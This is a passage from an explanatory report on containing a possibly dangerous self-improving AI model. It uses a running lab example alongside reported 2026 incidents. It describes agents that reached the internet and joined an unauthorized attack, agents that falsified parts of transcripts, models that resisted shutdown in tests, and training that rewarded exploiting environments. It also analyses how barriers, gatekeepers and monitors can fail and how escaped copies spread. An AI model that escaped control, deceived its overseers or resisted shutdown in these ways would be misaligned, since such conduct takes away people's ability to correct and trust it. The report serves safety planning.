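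Neither company has said what its pauses cost, but in the running case, where idle accelerators cost $1.9 million a day, a complete two-week stop would waste about $27 million of computing. The loss would be smaller if some machines kept working, as OpenAI's did on smaller training runs. A pause can also delay a product, which might cost far more than the idle machines.

Permanent monitoring could cost more than an occasional pause. If the laboratory monitored all 5,000 instances at an overhead of 20%, it would need 8,000 extra accelerators, which would cost $384,000 a day. After 70 days, monitoring would have cost as much as a complete two-week stop.

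OpenAI's figure applies only to the inference it monitors, and the company has not said what share of its total computing that is. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the total, the overhead would be 5% of all computing. The overhead also varies widely between training and evaluation jobs. It does not include the agents that attack OpenAI's own systems, which the company says used a vast amount of computing power.

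Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers would also cost about $3 million a month, even at the $250,000 a year assumed for each worker at the sealed site. Experienced engineers at an AI company usually cost much more. The reassignment would delay the projects they were working on before.

Developers could easily reverse the pauses because they kept what they needed to continue. Knowing whether a pause has lasted long enough is harder. OpenAI ended its first pause and restarted its largest run less than a month before a model reached the internet again.

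A pause also cannot undo what a model has already done outside the developer's systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity involving its agents, and those organizations may have had to check their own systems and change passwords.

Some restrictions have no end date. Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would look like. Anthropic has at least named reliable safeguards and monitoring as its condition, though it would still have to decide how reliable they must be.

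## Can isolation hold against a more capable system, and what is left if it fails?

Developers could still stop the models behind the 2026 incidents once they noticed a problem. A system that had improved itself several times might find weaknesses that no engineer knows about, and several writers argue that no form of isolation could hold it. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, as saying that people may call something impossible either because they have a mathematical proof or because they "can't see any way to do that". Critics of isolation have offered arguments of both kinds.

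### Anything useful that comes out is a channel

In his 2010 article *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined confining an AI to a simulated world, with no information passing between that world and ours. Such a system would be safe, but nobody could learn anything from it. Once people look at what it produces, information has escaped and can change what they do. Chalmers concluded that a completely leakproof system was either impossible or pointless. He still favored starting with simulated worlds, because people could study an AI there before giving it wider access.

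Chalmers is right about perfect isolation, but a very narrow channel is much safer than a wide one. One of the heaviest forms of containment that Babcock and colleagues list limits the AI to answering a few yes-or-no questions and securely shuffles the answers so that the AI cannot use them to manipulate its operators. Even without shuffling, 20 such answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million messages. At 20 answers a day, the research model in the running case would need about a billion years to send out its weights. It could send a random 20-character password in a week, but only to someone who knew how to read the answers.

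A narrow channel doesn't stop the model from lying. If the engineers ask whether the unapproved edit caused the jump in scores, one false answer could mislead them. They would do better to ask for something they can check. Suppose the model changed 1,000 lines of training code. The engineers could ask which half contains the line responsible for the jump, then which half of that half, and reach a single line after ten questions. They could then test the answer by training two small models, one with the line and one without. A lie would waste an experiment, but the engineers would not have to rely on anything the model told them without checking it.

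Restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers would make it less useful, and Babcock and colleagues accept that it would also make the AI much harder to develop and study. A laboratory that wanted the model to write software or long reports would need a wider channel, and Chalmers's objection would then have more force.

The laboratory can also limit the information the AI receives. Babcock and colleagues suggest withholding information about the researchers, the containment system and human psychology, because researchers control everything a contained AI learns. Experts disagree about how much this would help. Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could infer much of how the world works from very little data, while Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that it would need a lot of gradual observation.

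The suggestion dates from 2017 and suits modern language models less well, because they have usually been trained on much of the public internet before anyone considers isolating them. The laboratory could still withhold the guards' names and the details of its alarms, and prevent the model from accumulating knowledge of its operators across sessions.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether one person could talk another into releasing an AI. Over text chat, one person played a superintelligent AI in a box, and the other played a gatekeeper who had said beforehand that no AI could persuade them to open it. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason or none. The AI player could not offer real money or favors, while the gatekeeper stood to gain a small sum by holding out. The players published only the result.

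Yudkowsky played the AI and won the first two games. He later played three more for thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two, and then stopped. Babcock and colleagues note that others have replicated the result.

Five games are too few to estimate with any precision how often gatekeepers would give in. Three ended in release, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers, the same person played the AI every time, and releasing a fictional AI harms nobody. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can check whether the same approach would work on trained staff. Babcock and colleagues call this evidence informal. Still, the games show that a person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper using only text, and a more capable system might be more persuasive than any person, which is reason enough never to rely on a single gatekeeper.

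The rules of the game also left out some obvious defenses. The gatekeeper could open the box alone, and kept talking to an AI that was openly trying to get out. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, recommends that only a group should have the authority to release an AI, and that any attempt to manipulate the operators should trigger an immediate stop. He also recommends delaying operators' actions, keeping their personal details secret, and having someone else supervise them.

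The Guillotine design requires five of seven administrators to agree before anyone relaxes the isolation. If each had a 20% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least five would give in would be about 0.5%. If each had a 60% chance, the rate in Yudkowsky's five games, it would be 42%. A committee therefore protects well only if its members are already hard to persuade and those who give in do not lead others to do the same.

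### Why no program can recognize every harmful program

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues make the mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They prove that nobody can write a checker that reads any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.

Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in general. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to determine whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "finishes" and finishing if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong,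 so H cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a harm checker could be used to do H's job:

1. Suppose the harm checker exists.
2. Choose any program P and an input. P only calculates, so it harms nobody while it runs.
3. Write a new program that runs P on that input and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
4. Give the new program to the checker. It causes harm only if P finishes, so the checker's answer also reveals whether P finishes.
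5. Because P could be any program, the checker would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the harm checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound but narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to a checker that must judge every possible program correctly. A more cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never have to determine whether the programs it rejects are actually harmful.

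Isolation does not require predicting harm. A missing cable blocks every message, harmful or harmless, so the engineers who removed it need not know what the model would have sent. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas any real computer has a finite number of possible states and must eventually stop or repeat itself. This difference gives a laboratory no practical help, because one terabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight trillion possible states, far too many to check.

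The theorem matters most when the laboratory wants to use what the research model produces. No automatic test can correctly sort every program the model might write into safe and unsafe. Running a program to check it may also be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues make the same point about the AI itself, because a test to find out whether testing it is safe may itself be unsafe. The engineers could accept only programs simple enough that they can prove what each one does, or they could read the model's idea and write their own version.

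### Limits that intelligence does not remove

In their essay *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, about a 2025 RAND report they wrote, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND argue that a superintelligence would still be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. The one-way link is a simple example, because no amount of intelligence will make a light detector send anything back along the fiber.

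Encryption relies on a limit on computation. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. If all 40,000 accelerators in the running case each made 10^15 guesses a second, they would need about 135 billion years to try half of the keys, roughly ten times the age of the universe. A far more intelligent system with the same hardware would be no better at blind guessing. But it might find a mistake in the encryption software or persuade someone to reveal the key. Mathematicians also have not proved that the ciphers in common use can't be broken faster than by guessing.

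Gruetzemacher says this work aims to force a superintelligence to depend on attacks that might well fail or attract attention, such as persuading people. Defenders would block the attacks that are certain to work and watch for the others. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online critique of the RAND report, welcomes the attempt to revive containment but raises doubts about how hard it would be. RAND itself presents the feasibility of such safeguards as a hypothesis.

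The online essay *Option control* describes the ideal as an AI with no option that has a real chance of leading to a takeover, so that preventing one would not depend on the AI's motives. The essay also examines a common reason for doubting that this is possible, the idea that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. That idea is more plausible for a system at large in the world than for one instance in a sealed room with 16 accelerators, because the room removes most of the system's options.

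Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and he sees confinement mainly as a way to gain time. He deliberately analyzes the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he does not count partial safety as safety when human survival is at stake. The laboratory in the running case has an easier problem, since its model has shown one surprising gain and the engineers can still stop it. Isolation is more likely to keep a model from becoming a superintelligence than to contain one that already has.

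### Containment as a temporary aid to testing

Babcock and colleagues defend containment but agree that it is no long-term solution. They want developers to use it while building AI that needs less containment. Ideally, such an AI would be "corrigible", meaning that it helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. It would also have learned what people value and act on it. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but Babcock and colleagues think developers are very unlikely to get both right at the first attempt and will need containment for their mistakes until they do.

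Their 2016 paper sets out six requirements for such a container, which can be applied to the running case as follows.

| Requirement | In the running case |
|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | No network, no radio signals, and no files left over from earlier tests |
| Protect the logs | The model cannot alter the record of its own edit |
| Allow reliable checks | The model can neither remove an alarm nor inspect it closely |
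| Make tests repeatable | Engineers can rerun a session and get the same result |
| Reset securely | The hardware returns to a known state after every test |
| Keep tests apart | Two instances cannot exchange messages |

An air gap mainly helps with the first requirement. Repeatable tests are difficult with large models because accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences can eventually change a word in the output. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, though they thought a combination of existing tools and a few new ones could.

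Good behavior in the container is also weak evidence of good behavior outside. Babcock and colleagues expect an AI that knows it is being tested to try to pass, even if it lacks the property the test measures. The engineers can learn a lot from what the model can do and from any rule it breaks, but less from the fact that it has broken none.

Turchin suggests limiting how often anyone uses a powerful model, because each use carries some risk. Heavy use can turn a small risk per question into a near certainty. To illustrate with invented rates, if one use in 10,000 led to a disastrous error, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one would be about 90%. In the running case, a single sealed instance answering 20 questions a day would take 50 days to reach 1,000 uses. If the laboratory left all 5,000 instances running and each handled 100 requests a day, it could expect 50 disastrous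 errors a day at the same error rate.

### Why extra layers can add so little

Any barrier may have a flaw, so most designs use several. Turchin's model, borrowed from nuclear power plants, has four levels of defense. First, the AI should be safe by design. Second, engineers should limit its abilities and stop it at the first sign of rebellion. Third, isolation should hold it if they miss that sign. Fourth, they should have some means of fighting it if it gets out. He considers preventing unlimited self-improvement the main purpose of boxing, much as a reactor's controls exist to stop a runaway chain reaction.

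Turchin calculates that even poor measures could work well together. If a laboratory used 30 measures, each with a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all 30 would fail is about 4% (0.9^30). He does not think this would hold a superintelligence, and he expects any containment to fail eventually. The 4% figure assumes that the measures fail independently. If there were a 20% chance that a single cause would defeat them all at once, the chance that all 30 would fail would rise to about 23%.

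A fault tree is a good way to find such causes. Engineers put the event they fear at the top and the events that could lead to it below. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) applies this method to an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. In its tree, a catastrophe happens only if superintelligence is possible by this route, someone builds the first self-improving AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

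Barrett and Baum divide the failure of containment into two parts, failing to limit the AI's improvement and failing to hold the superintelligence that results. They join these with an OR gate, which means either failure is enough, but their explanation requires both. An AND gate fits it better, because the AI has to become superintelligent before it can escape as a superintelligence. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, but the choice of gate can make a large difference. If the two failures were independent and had chances of 20% and 10%, the chance that containment fails would be 28% with an OR gate and 2% with an AND gate.

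For a smaller example, suppose the feared event in the running case is that the research model copies its weights to an outside computer. It would have to get out of its virtual machine, get past the block on outside traffic, and avoid a monitor that freezes the instances. If these barriers fail 10%, 5% and 10% of the time, then under an AND gate the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

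Now suppose one administrator's account can change the settings of all three barriers, and the model has a 2% chance of gaining control of it. The tree then needs an OR gate at the top, because the weights can get out either through that account or through three separate failures. The total probability is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0005, or about 2%, which is 41 times the original figure.

| Arrangement | Chance that the weights get out |
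|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 0.05% |
| Three barriers that share an account | 2.05% |
| The same, with a fourth barrier that fails 10% of the time and uses the same account | 2.00% |
| Three barriers that share an account half as likely to fall under the model's control | 1.05% |
| Three barriers with separate accounts, and a 5% chance that the model is much stronger than expected | 1.13% |

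Better protection for the account halves the risk, while the fourth barrier barely reduces it. A laboratory that judged its safety by the number of barriers would add the fourth barrier instead. Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of mechanism, which reduces the chance that one flaw will defeat them all. Having separate administrators and equipment from different suppliers would also help.

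The last row of the table shows a shared cause of failure that is much harder to remove. Each barrier in that row would fail 60% of the time against the stronger model, and if the model got past all three, its greater ability would probably be the reason each time. Multiplying the average failure rates would understate this risk even if the averages were accurate. Averaged over both possibilities, the barriers fail 12.5%, 7.75% and 12.5% of the time, and multiplying those figures gives 0.12%, about a ninth of the true risk. The engineers in the running case have just seen a successor score far above their forecast, so they should be especially reluctant to multiply failure rates measured on older models.

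### Degrees of failure and classes of response

A failure of isolation could be anything from a stray message to a global emergency. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, sort loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
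- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

They derived these degrees by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and they treat the boundaries as approximate. In the running case, the unapproved edit would be a deviation if it stayed within the laboratory. A copy of the model attacking hospitals from rented computers could be a bounded loss of control. Gruetzemacher uses the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Only the hospital attack would count under that definition.

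Apollo's playbook focuses on what people give a model rather than on guesses about its capabilities or inclinations. Stix and colleagues advise developers to examine the model's setting, its permissions, and the resources through which it can affect the world. They count AI research and development as a potentially high-stakes setting. Following this advice, developers would ask whether the research model needed access to the training code and, if so, whether it could be limited to proposing changes.

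They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability" eventually, in which AI systems have or could get enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger might be a hostile goal or a simple malfunction, so solving the problem of AI's goals would not remove the danger. They therefore want emergency plans that are easy to put into action, alongside tests and monitoring.

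Gruetzemacher grades the response by how much of the outside world it disrupts. The examples below apply his classes to the running case.

| Class | What responders restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond local, targeted measures | The laboratory stops the instances at its own site |
| 1 | Particular computing clusters, networks or robots | Cloud companies shut down regions where a copy may be running |
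| 2 | Critical infrastructure across a wide area, including power | Governments cut electricity to large regions |

He proposes using a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. This makes Class 2 very hard to justify, because a wide power cut could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve it for an imminent loss of human power over the future, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level.

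The rule is sensible but hard to apply in time. Officials would have to estimate how much damage an AI might do after it left the systems that recorded its behavior. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and acknowledges that some incidents might unfold faster than people can decide what to do.

### Why one copy outside changes the problem

The laboratory's controls work only on its own machines. A copy outside runs on someone else's computer, and the owner may not know the model is there or may be in another country.

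The outside copy may also regain internet access, collect training text and rent more accelerators, so the slow hardware of the sealed site would no longer limit its self-improvement. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on a few machines that responders can identify. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and these measures would be most useful in that period.

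Once there are several copies of the AI, responders have to find all of them, because any surviving copy could start the problem again. If they had an independent 90% chance of finding each copy, they would have about a 35% chance of finding all of them if there were 10, and about a 0.5% chance if there were 50.

Suppose there are 100 copies, responders remove a fixed share of them each day, and each surviving copy then makes one more. If responders remove 60%, the remaining 40 become 80, and the total falls below one after three weeks. If they remove only 40%, the remaining 60 become 120, and after three weeks there are about 4,600. The number of copies shrinks only if responders remove more than half each day, so a small difference in speed at the start can determine whether the copies die out or multiply.

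Real copies would have trouble doubling every day. Each copy of the research model needs eight accelerators, which would cost $384 a day at $2 an hour each. The 4,600 copies would need 36,800 accelerators, and it would be hard to hide either renting them for about $1.8 million a day or stealing that much computing. A smaller model that ran on an ordinary computer would be much harder to find. The research model's size is therefore some protection, though it might be able to train a smaller version of itself.

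### Three ways to stop an AI worldwide

*How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article, begins with the question of whether people could just turn the AI off. It discusses Vermeer's 2025 analysis for RAND of what governments could do if copies of the AI had already spread around the world. Vermeer considered shutting down the internet, using specialized AI tools, and detonating a nuclear weapon high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse.

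Shutting down the internet could make it harder for an AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer doubts it would be fully effective, because the internet has many alternative routes and operators worldwide. A shutdown would also severely disrupt essential services. Gruetzemacher notes that a partial shutdown might still be useful, though the AI would probably keep spreading in the parts that stayed connected. Copies already running would continue as long as they had power.

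The specialized tools would be more selective. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and destroy copies of the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly through computers and compete with the rogue for memory and processing power. Vermeer considers both speculative, doubts that they would work against a sophisticated opponent, and warns that people might lose control of them. Gruetzemacher says a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was chasing, so releasing one might give governments a second problem. He thinks such tools would be more useful for removing an AI after other measures had contained it.

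The most destructive option would be an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere, which could damage electronics and power lines over a huge area below. In 1962, an American test about 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out some streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometers away, but most of the islands' equipment kept working.

At that height, an explosion has a direct line of sight to only about 3% of the Earth's surface. Covering the whole planet would take more than 30 explosions even if their areas didn't overlap, and shielded computers might still survive. Other countries could mistake the launches for a nuclear attack. The damage to power grids would also harm people everywhere, including those trying to find the AI.

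Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. This is a strong argument for trying to isolate the AI while all its copies are still in one place, even if the isolation is imperfect.

Governments could also prepare to limit the damage from an escape, which Gruetzemacher calls resilience. He suggests that large power systems should have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a network, and that robots should stop working unless they regularly receive a coded authorization from people. He also wants societies to be able to survive the response itself. Officials would be more willing to shut down a network if hospitals and food suppliers could manage without it for a while. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted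 on their findings.

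## Should the AI be shut down or kept running in isolation?

While every known copy of the research model is still inside, the laboratory in the running example has to decide whether to shut it down. It could run one instance in the sealed facility only for study, or many instances behind a boundary to continue useful research. It could also stop every instance and either keep an encrypted copy of the weights or delete them.

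| Option | Remaining risk | Evidence preserved | Lost service | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run in isolation for study | Medium, from escape or manipulation of staff | Weights, logs and new behavior to observe | Nearly all of the model's research work | Staff can stop it at any time, but cannot undo an escape |
| Run in isolation for useful work | Highest, because many instances send out code and reports | The same, though ordinary work may bury it | Some, because work is slower without outside connections | Staff can stop it, but may already have used its output |
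| Stop and keep the weights | Low, from theft or an unapproved restart | Weights and existing logs | All of the model's work | High, because staff can restart it |
| Stop and delete the weights | Lowest, from a missed copy or a similar new model | Logs and training code only | All of the model's work, permanently | None, short of training again |

Customers lose nothing under any of these options, because they use the older version. Staff could use it too, so they would lose only the difference in quality between the two models.

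Running the model for useful work is the hardest option to defend. Its code and reports would leave the facility, and no automatic test can reliably separate the safe ones from the unsafe. If the work was AI research, the model would also keep shaping its successors, which the laboratory wanted to stop. An exception might be output that people can check completely, such as a mathematical proof that a small, trusted program can verify. It is harder to choose between studying the model and storing it.

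### The case for stopping

Shutting the model down prevents it from editing code, training a successor or talking to anyone, all of which it could at least attempt while running. Even two servers have enough computing power to adjust the existing weights. Engineers can lock the weights and training code, but in the first hours after the discovery they do not know which of those locks the model can already get past.

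The risk of escape also grows with time. Suppose a dangerous model in the sealed facility has a 2% chance of escaping over 60 days, or about 0.034% a day. At the same daily rate, the chance reaches 10% in a little over ten months. Each extra day gives the model more contact with staff and more chances to exploit faulty equipment.

Shutting the AI down leaves most other options open, because the laboratory can restart a stored model later but cannot take back a copy that has escaped. Waiting might also make the model harder to stop. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, though Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this is weak evidence of how models would behave when people give clear reasons and a catastrophe is at stake.

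OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports stopping early, although it involved unauthorized access, not self-improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet. The evaluation continued after an alert in June, and the breach followed in July. Stopping in June would have delayed some test results, whereas the breach contributed to a two-week pause in training.

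However, stopping the AI is harder to reverse than it looks. The instances lose their working memory unless engineers save it first. The people who understand the model move to other projects, and a temporary stop can turn into years of storage with nobody assigned to investigate. Stopping the model also doesn't change the training process that produced it.

### The case for running

Some causes may appear only while the model is running. The research model might edit its training code only after many hours on one task, or only when it holds a particular credential. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish, among other things, whether the agent in an AI incident would have behaved even worse in other circumstances. Logs record only what happened, so answering that usually means running the model again. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks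 or months.

The next model may also share the fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model both took part in the July incident, and that the research model was the main driver. The Next Web reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Retiring one model would not correct a fault like that, because the company might train the next one the same way. The laboratory in the running case needs to know whether its problem lies in one set of weights or in its training methods.

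This is a strong argument for investigating but a weaker one for running the model, because engineers can look for faulty rewards in the training records and test the unapproved edit on small models without starting the research model.

Finally, a rival may reach the same point a few months later without knowing what to look for. This is a reason to keep the model running, but only if the laboratory would share its findings in time to help. The laboratory would also need to describe the warning signs without publishing the edit that produced such a large gain, since rivals might want to copy it.

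Neither the research model nor any assistant trained on its output should help prepare the decision, because their arguments for keeping the model running could be a form of shutdown avoidance. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes practical-sounding objections in its definition of shutdown avoidance, such as the risks of switching systems, money already spent and the loss of institutional memory. People raise the same objections, and sometimes they are right.

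### What stored weights and logs can reveal

Investigators can learn a lot from logs. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the main events in order and explains how roughly 1,200 agents cooperated, and why agents joined an attack they recognized was outside their assigned tasks.

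However, a small fraction of the activity was missing from the records, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The investigators had so much text to analyze that they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also could not explain why many of the runs had ended at about the same time on July 12.

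Stored weights are harder to interpret. Engineers can compare the file with an earlier version and see which numbers changed, but this rarely reveals what the change does. Most methods for studying what a model has learned require running it, because they involve giving it inputs and observing the result. Adjusting a few parameters to bring out hidden behavior, as in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours*, also requires running the model. No published test appears to show how much investigators can learn from weights they never run.

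The engineers may not need to run the model for long. If they prepared 1,000 questions and limited each answer to 500 tokens, the model would finish in under three minutes at the sealed site's top speed of 3,200 tokens a second. It would need no tools and no memory of earlier questions, and the engineers could switch it off before anyone read the answers. This test would miss faults that appear only during long tasks, but it would expose the laboratory to a running model for minutes instead of months.

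### A rule for comparing the two

A simple formula combines the main considerations. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous, let e be the chance that it escapes while running, and s the chance that its weights get out of storage over the same 60 days. L is the loss if either happens, V is the value of studying the model, and D is the cost of stopping it.

Running the model has an expected loss of p × e × L, but the laboratory gains V. Storing it has an expected loss of p × s × L, and the laboratory pays D. Running is therefore better only if:

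p(e − s)L < V + D

Suppose p is 0.15, the chance that a single alarm was genuine in the earlier calculation. If e is 0.02, s is 0.002 and L is $1,000 million, the left side is 0.15 × (0.02 − 0.002) × $1,000 million = $2.7 million. The study and the avoided cost of stopping would together have to be worth more than that. If e is 0.1, they would have to be worth more than $14.7 million.

| Situation | p | e | s | L | Left side |
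|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2.7 |
| Weaker isolation | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 14.7 |
| Stronger evidence of danger | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 16.0 |
| Poorly guarded storage | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Larger possible loss | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 100,000 | 270 |

If the choice is between studying the model and storing it, D is close to zero because the model does no ordinary work either way, so the case for running it depends almost entirely on V. If 60 days of study were worth $5 million after paying the staff, running the model would be better as long as e was below about 3.5%. If the model would do useful work when not stopped, D is larger, but e is larger too, because more instances are running and more of their output leaves the boundary.

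In the formula, V should include only what the laboratory would lose by waiting, because a stored model can still be studied later. Suppose the whole study is worth $5 million now and would be worth $4 million after a month's delay. Running the model now on the original cluster, where e might be 0.1, would gain $1 million at an expected cost of $14.7 million, so the laboratory should stop it. A month later, in a sealed room where e is 0.02, the study would still be worth $4 million at an expected cost of $2.7 million, so the laboratory should start it. The laboratory can therefore accept both arguments by stopping the model first and running it again when the room is ready.

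Using average values for e and L can also greatly understate the risk, because a stronger model would be more likely to escape and do more damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model is much stronger than the engineers think, with e at 0.5 and L at 10,000. The left side then rises from 2.7 to about 77, whereas using the averages of e and L would give only about 19.

### When nobody can agree on the loss

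L is the hardest value to estimate because some people think a self-improving AI could kill everyone. If every escape by a dangerous model would kill all eight billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, L is $80 quadrillion. The left side of the starting case is then about $216 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. If only one escape in 10,000 would kill everyone, the left side falls to about $22 billion, not counting smaller disasters. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

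If L has no upper limit, even a tiny difference between e and s rules out running the model. But a stored file also has some chance of getting out, so the same reasoning rules out storage. Deletion carries some risk too, since the engineers might miss a copy or train a similar model later. The formula then gives every option an infinite expected loss, so it can't be used to rank them.

However, the value of study may also grow with L, because the main reason to study the research model is to prevent a later model from causing the same kind of disaster. If the study would reduce the chance of that disaster by k, then V is k × L. When L is very large, D hardly matters and L cancels from both sides, so running is better only if p(e − s) is less than k.

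In the starting case, keeping the model running is better only if k, the amount by which the study lowers the chance that the next model causes the disaster, is more than 0.27 percentage points. If the next model had a 2% chance of causing the disaster and the study removed a fifth of that risk, k would be 0.4 points and running would be better. With the weaker isolation, k would have to exceed 1.47 points, so the laboratory should stop the model. People who disagree about the size of the disaster could still use this comparison, but they would have to estimate k. An enthusiastic research team could easily overestimate it, especially if the model might deceive them during the study.

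### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

These calculations all depend on people noticing a problem in time and stopping the model. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) explores a proposal for the AI to stop itself. Developers would give it the primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of being helpful. While it was too weak to reach its off switch, its best option would be to help people. If it became too capable, it would be able to reach the switch and would use it, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

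Conitzer builds on *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), which proposed AIs whose only final goal is shutdown. The paper lists unexpected recursive self-improvement among the abilities developers may want to prevent. In one example, the shutdown button is in a safe that an AI could open only if it had learned to hack. Developers could also give the AI access to the button as a reward for completing its work.

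Conitzer's version has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The developers make the inner one weak enough that any ability they would consider dangerous is enough to get out of it. The shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox, and the outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. If they are worried about manipulation, for example, they could let the AI out of the inner sandbox when it solves puzzles about what other people think. Those puzzles should be easier than manipulating a real person, so the AI would solve them first. An AI may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire, but in this design it would have a reason to set the tripwire off.

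Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately get out and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

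Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show how hard it would be to make the method foolproof. The running case shows the problem with the second assumption, since an unexpectedly large jump first made the engineers suspicious. Suppose an AI can leave the inner sandbox at an ability level of 80 and becomes dangerous at 100. If one version scores 70 and its successor scores 120, the developers never test a model in between, so they get no warning.

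The third assumption could fail because training does not always produce the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) warns that an AI might come to value the steps that lead towards shutdown, and then stay on to keep taking them. Goldstein and Robinson note that it might instead learn to care about the button itself, and disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. They also accept that their proposal would not help much against an AI that behaves safely only during tests, or one whose goals later change.

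Even an AI with the right goal might pursue it in a harmful way. It could create other AIs to make sure its shutdown succeeded, or cause great destruction to shut itself down. Conitzer would therefore specify a quick and graceful shutdown with little effect on the outside world, but those terms are hard to define precisely. Another danger is that the AI works well for years and then finds a way to shut itself down after people have come to depend on it.

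The fourth assumption depends on what the developers do. After the AI shut itself down, a company might make the inner sandbox harder to leave and start again. If the company kept doing this, it would eventually be running a dangerous AI with no working valve.

A self-improving model that can edit its training code might produce a successor without the shutdown goal. The developers would also have to define what shutdown means for a model with 5,000 instances. If each instance's goal were only to stop itself, the first to succeed would leave the other 4,999 running.

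A less drastic approach is to train an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad examines one such method, which researchers tested in simple grid games, and objects that it makes the AI less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or press a button to extend the game and collect ten. An ordinary agent would extend it every time, while an indifferent one would choose each length about half the time and collect 5.5 coins on average. A developer might accept that loss for a very dangerous system, but Thorstad thinks researchers should first establish how serious a problem shutdown resistance is.

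Neither approach can settle whether to shut down the research model in the running example or keep it running in isolation. The research model was not trained to seek shutdown, and giving it that goal now would mean training a model the engineers already distrust. The laboratory could test the idea on a small, harmless model before using it in the next large one.

### Whether to delete the weights

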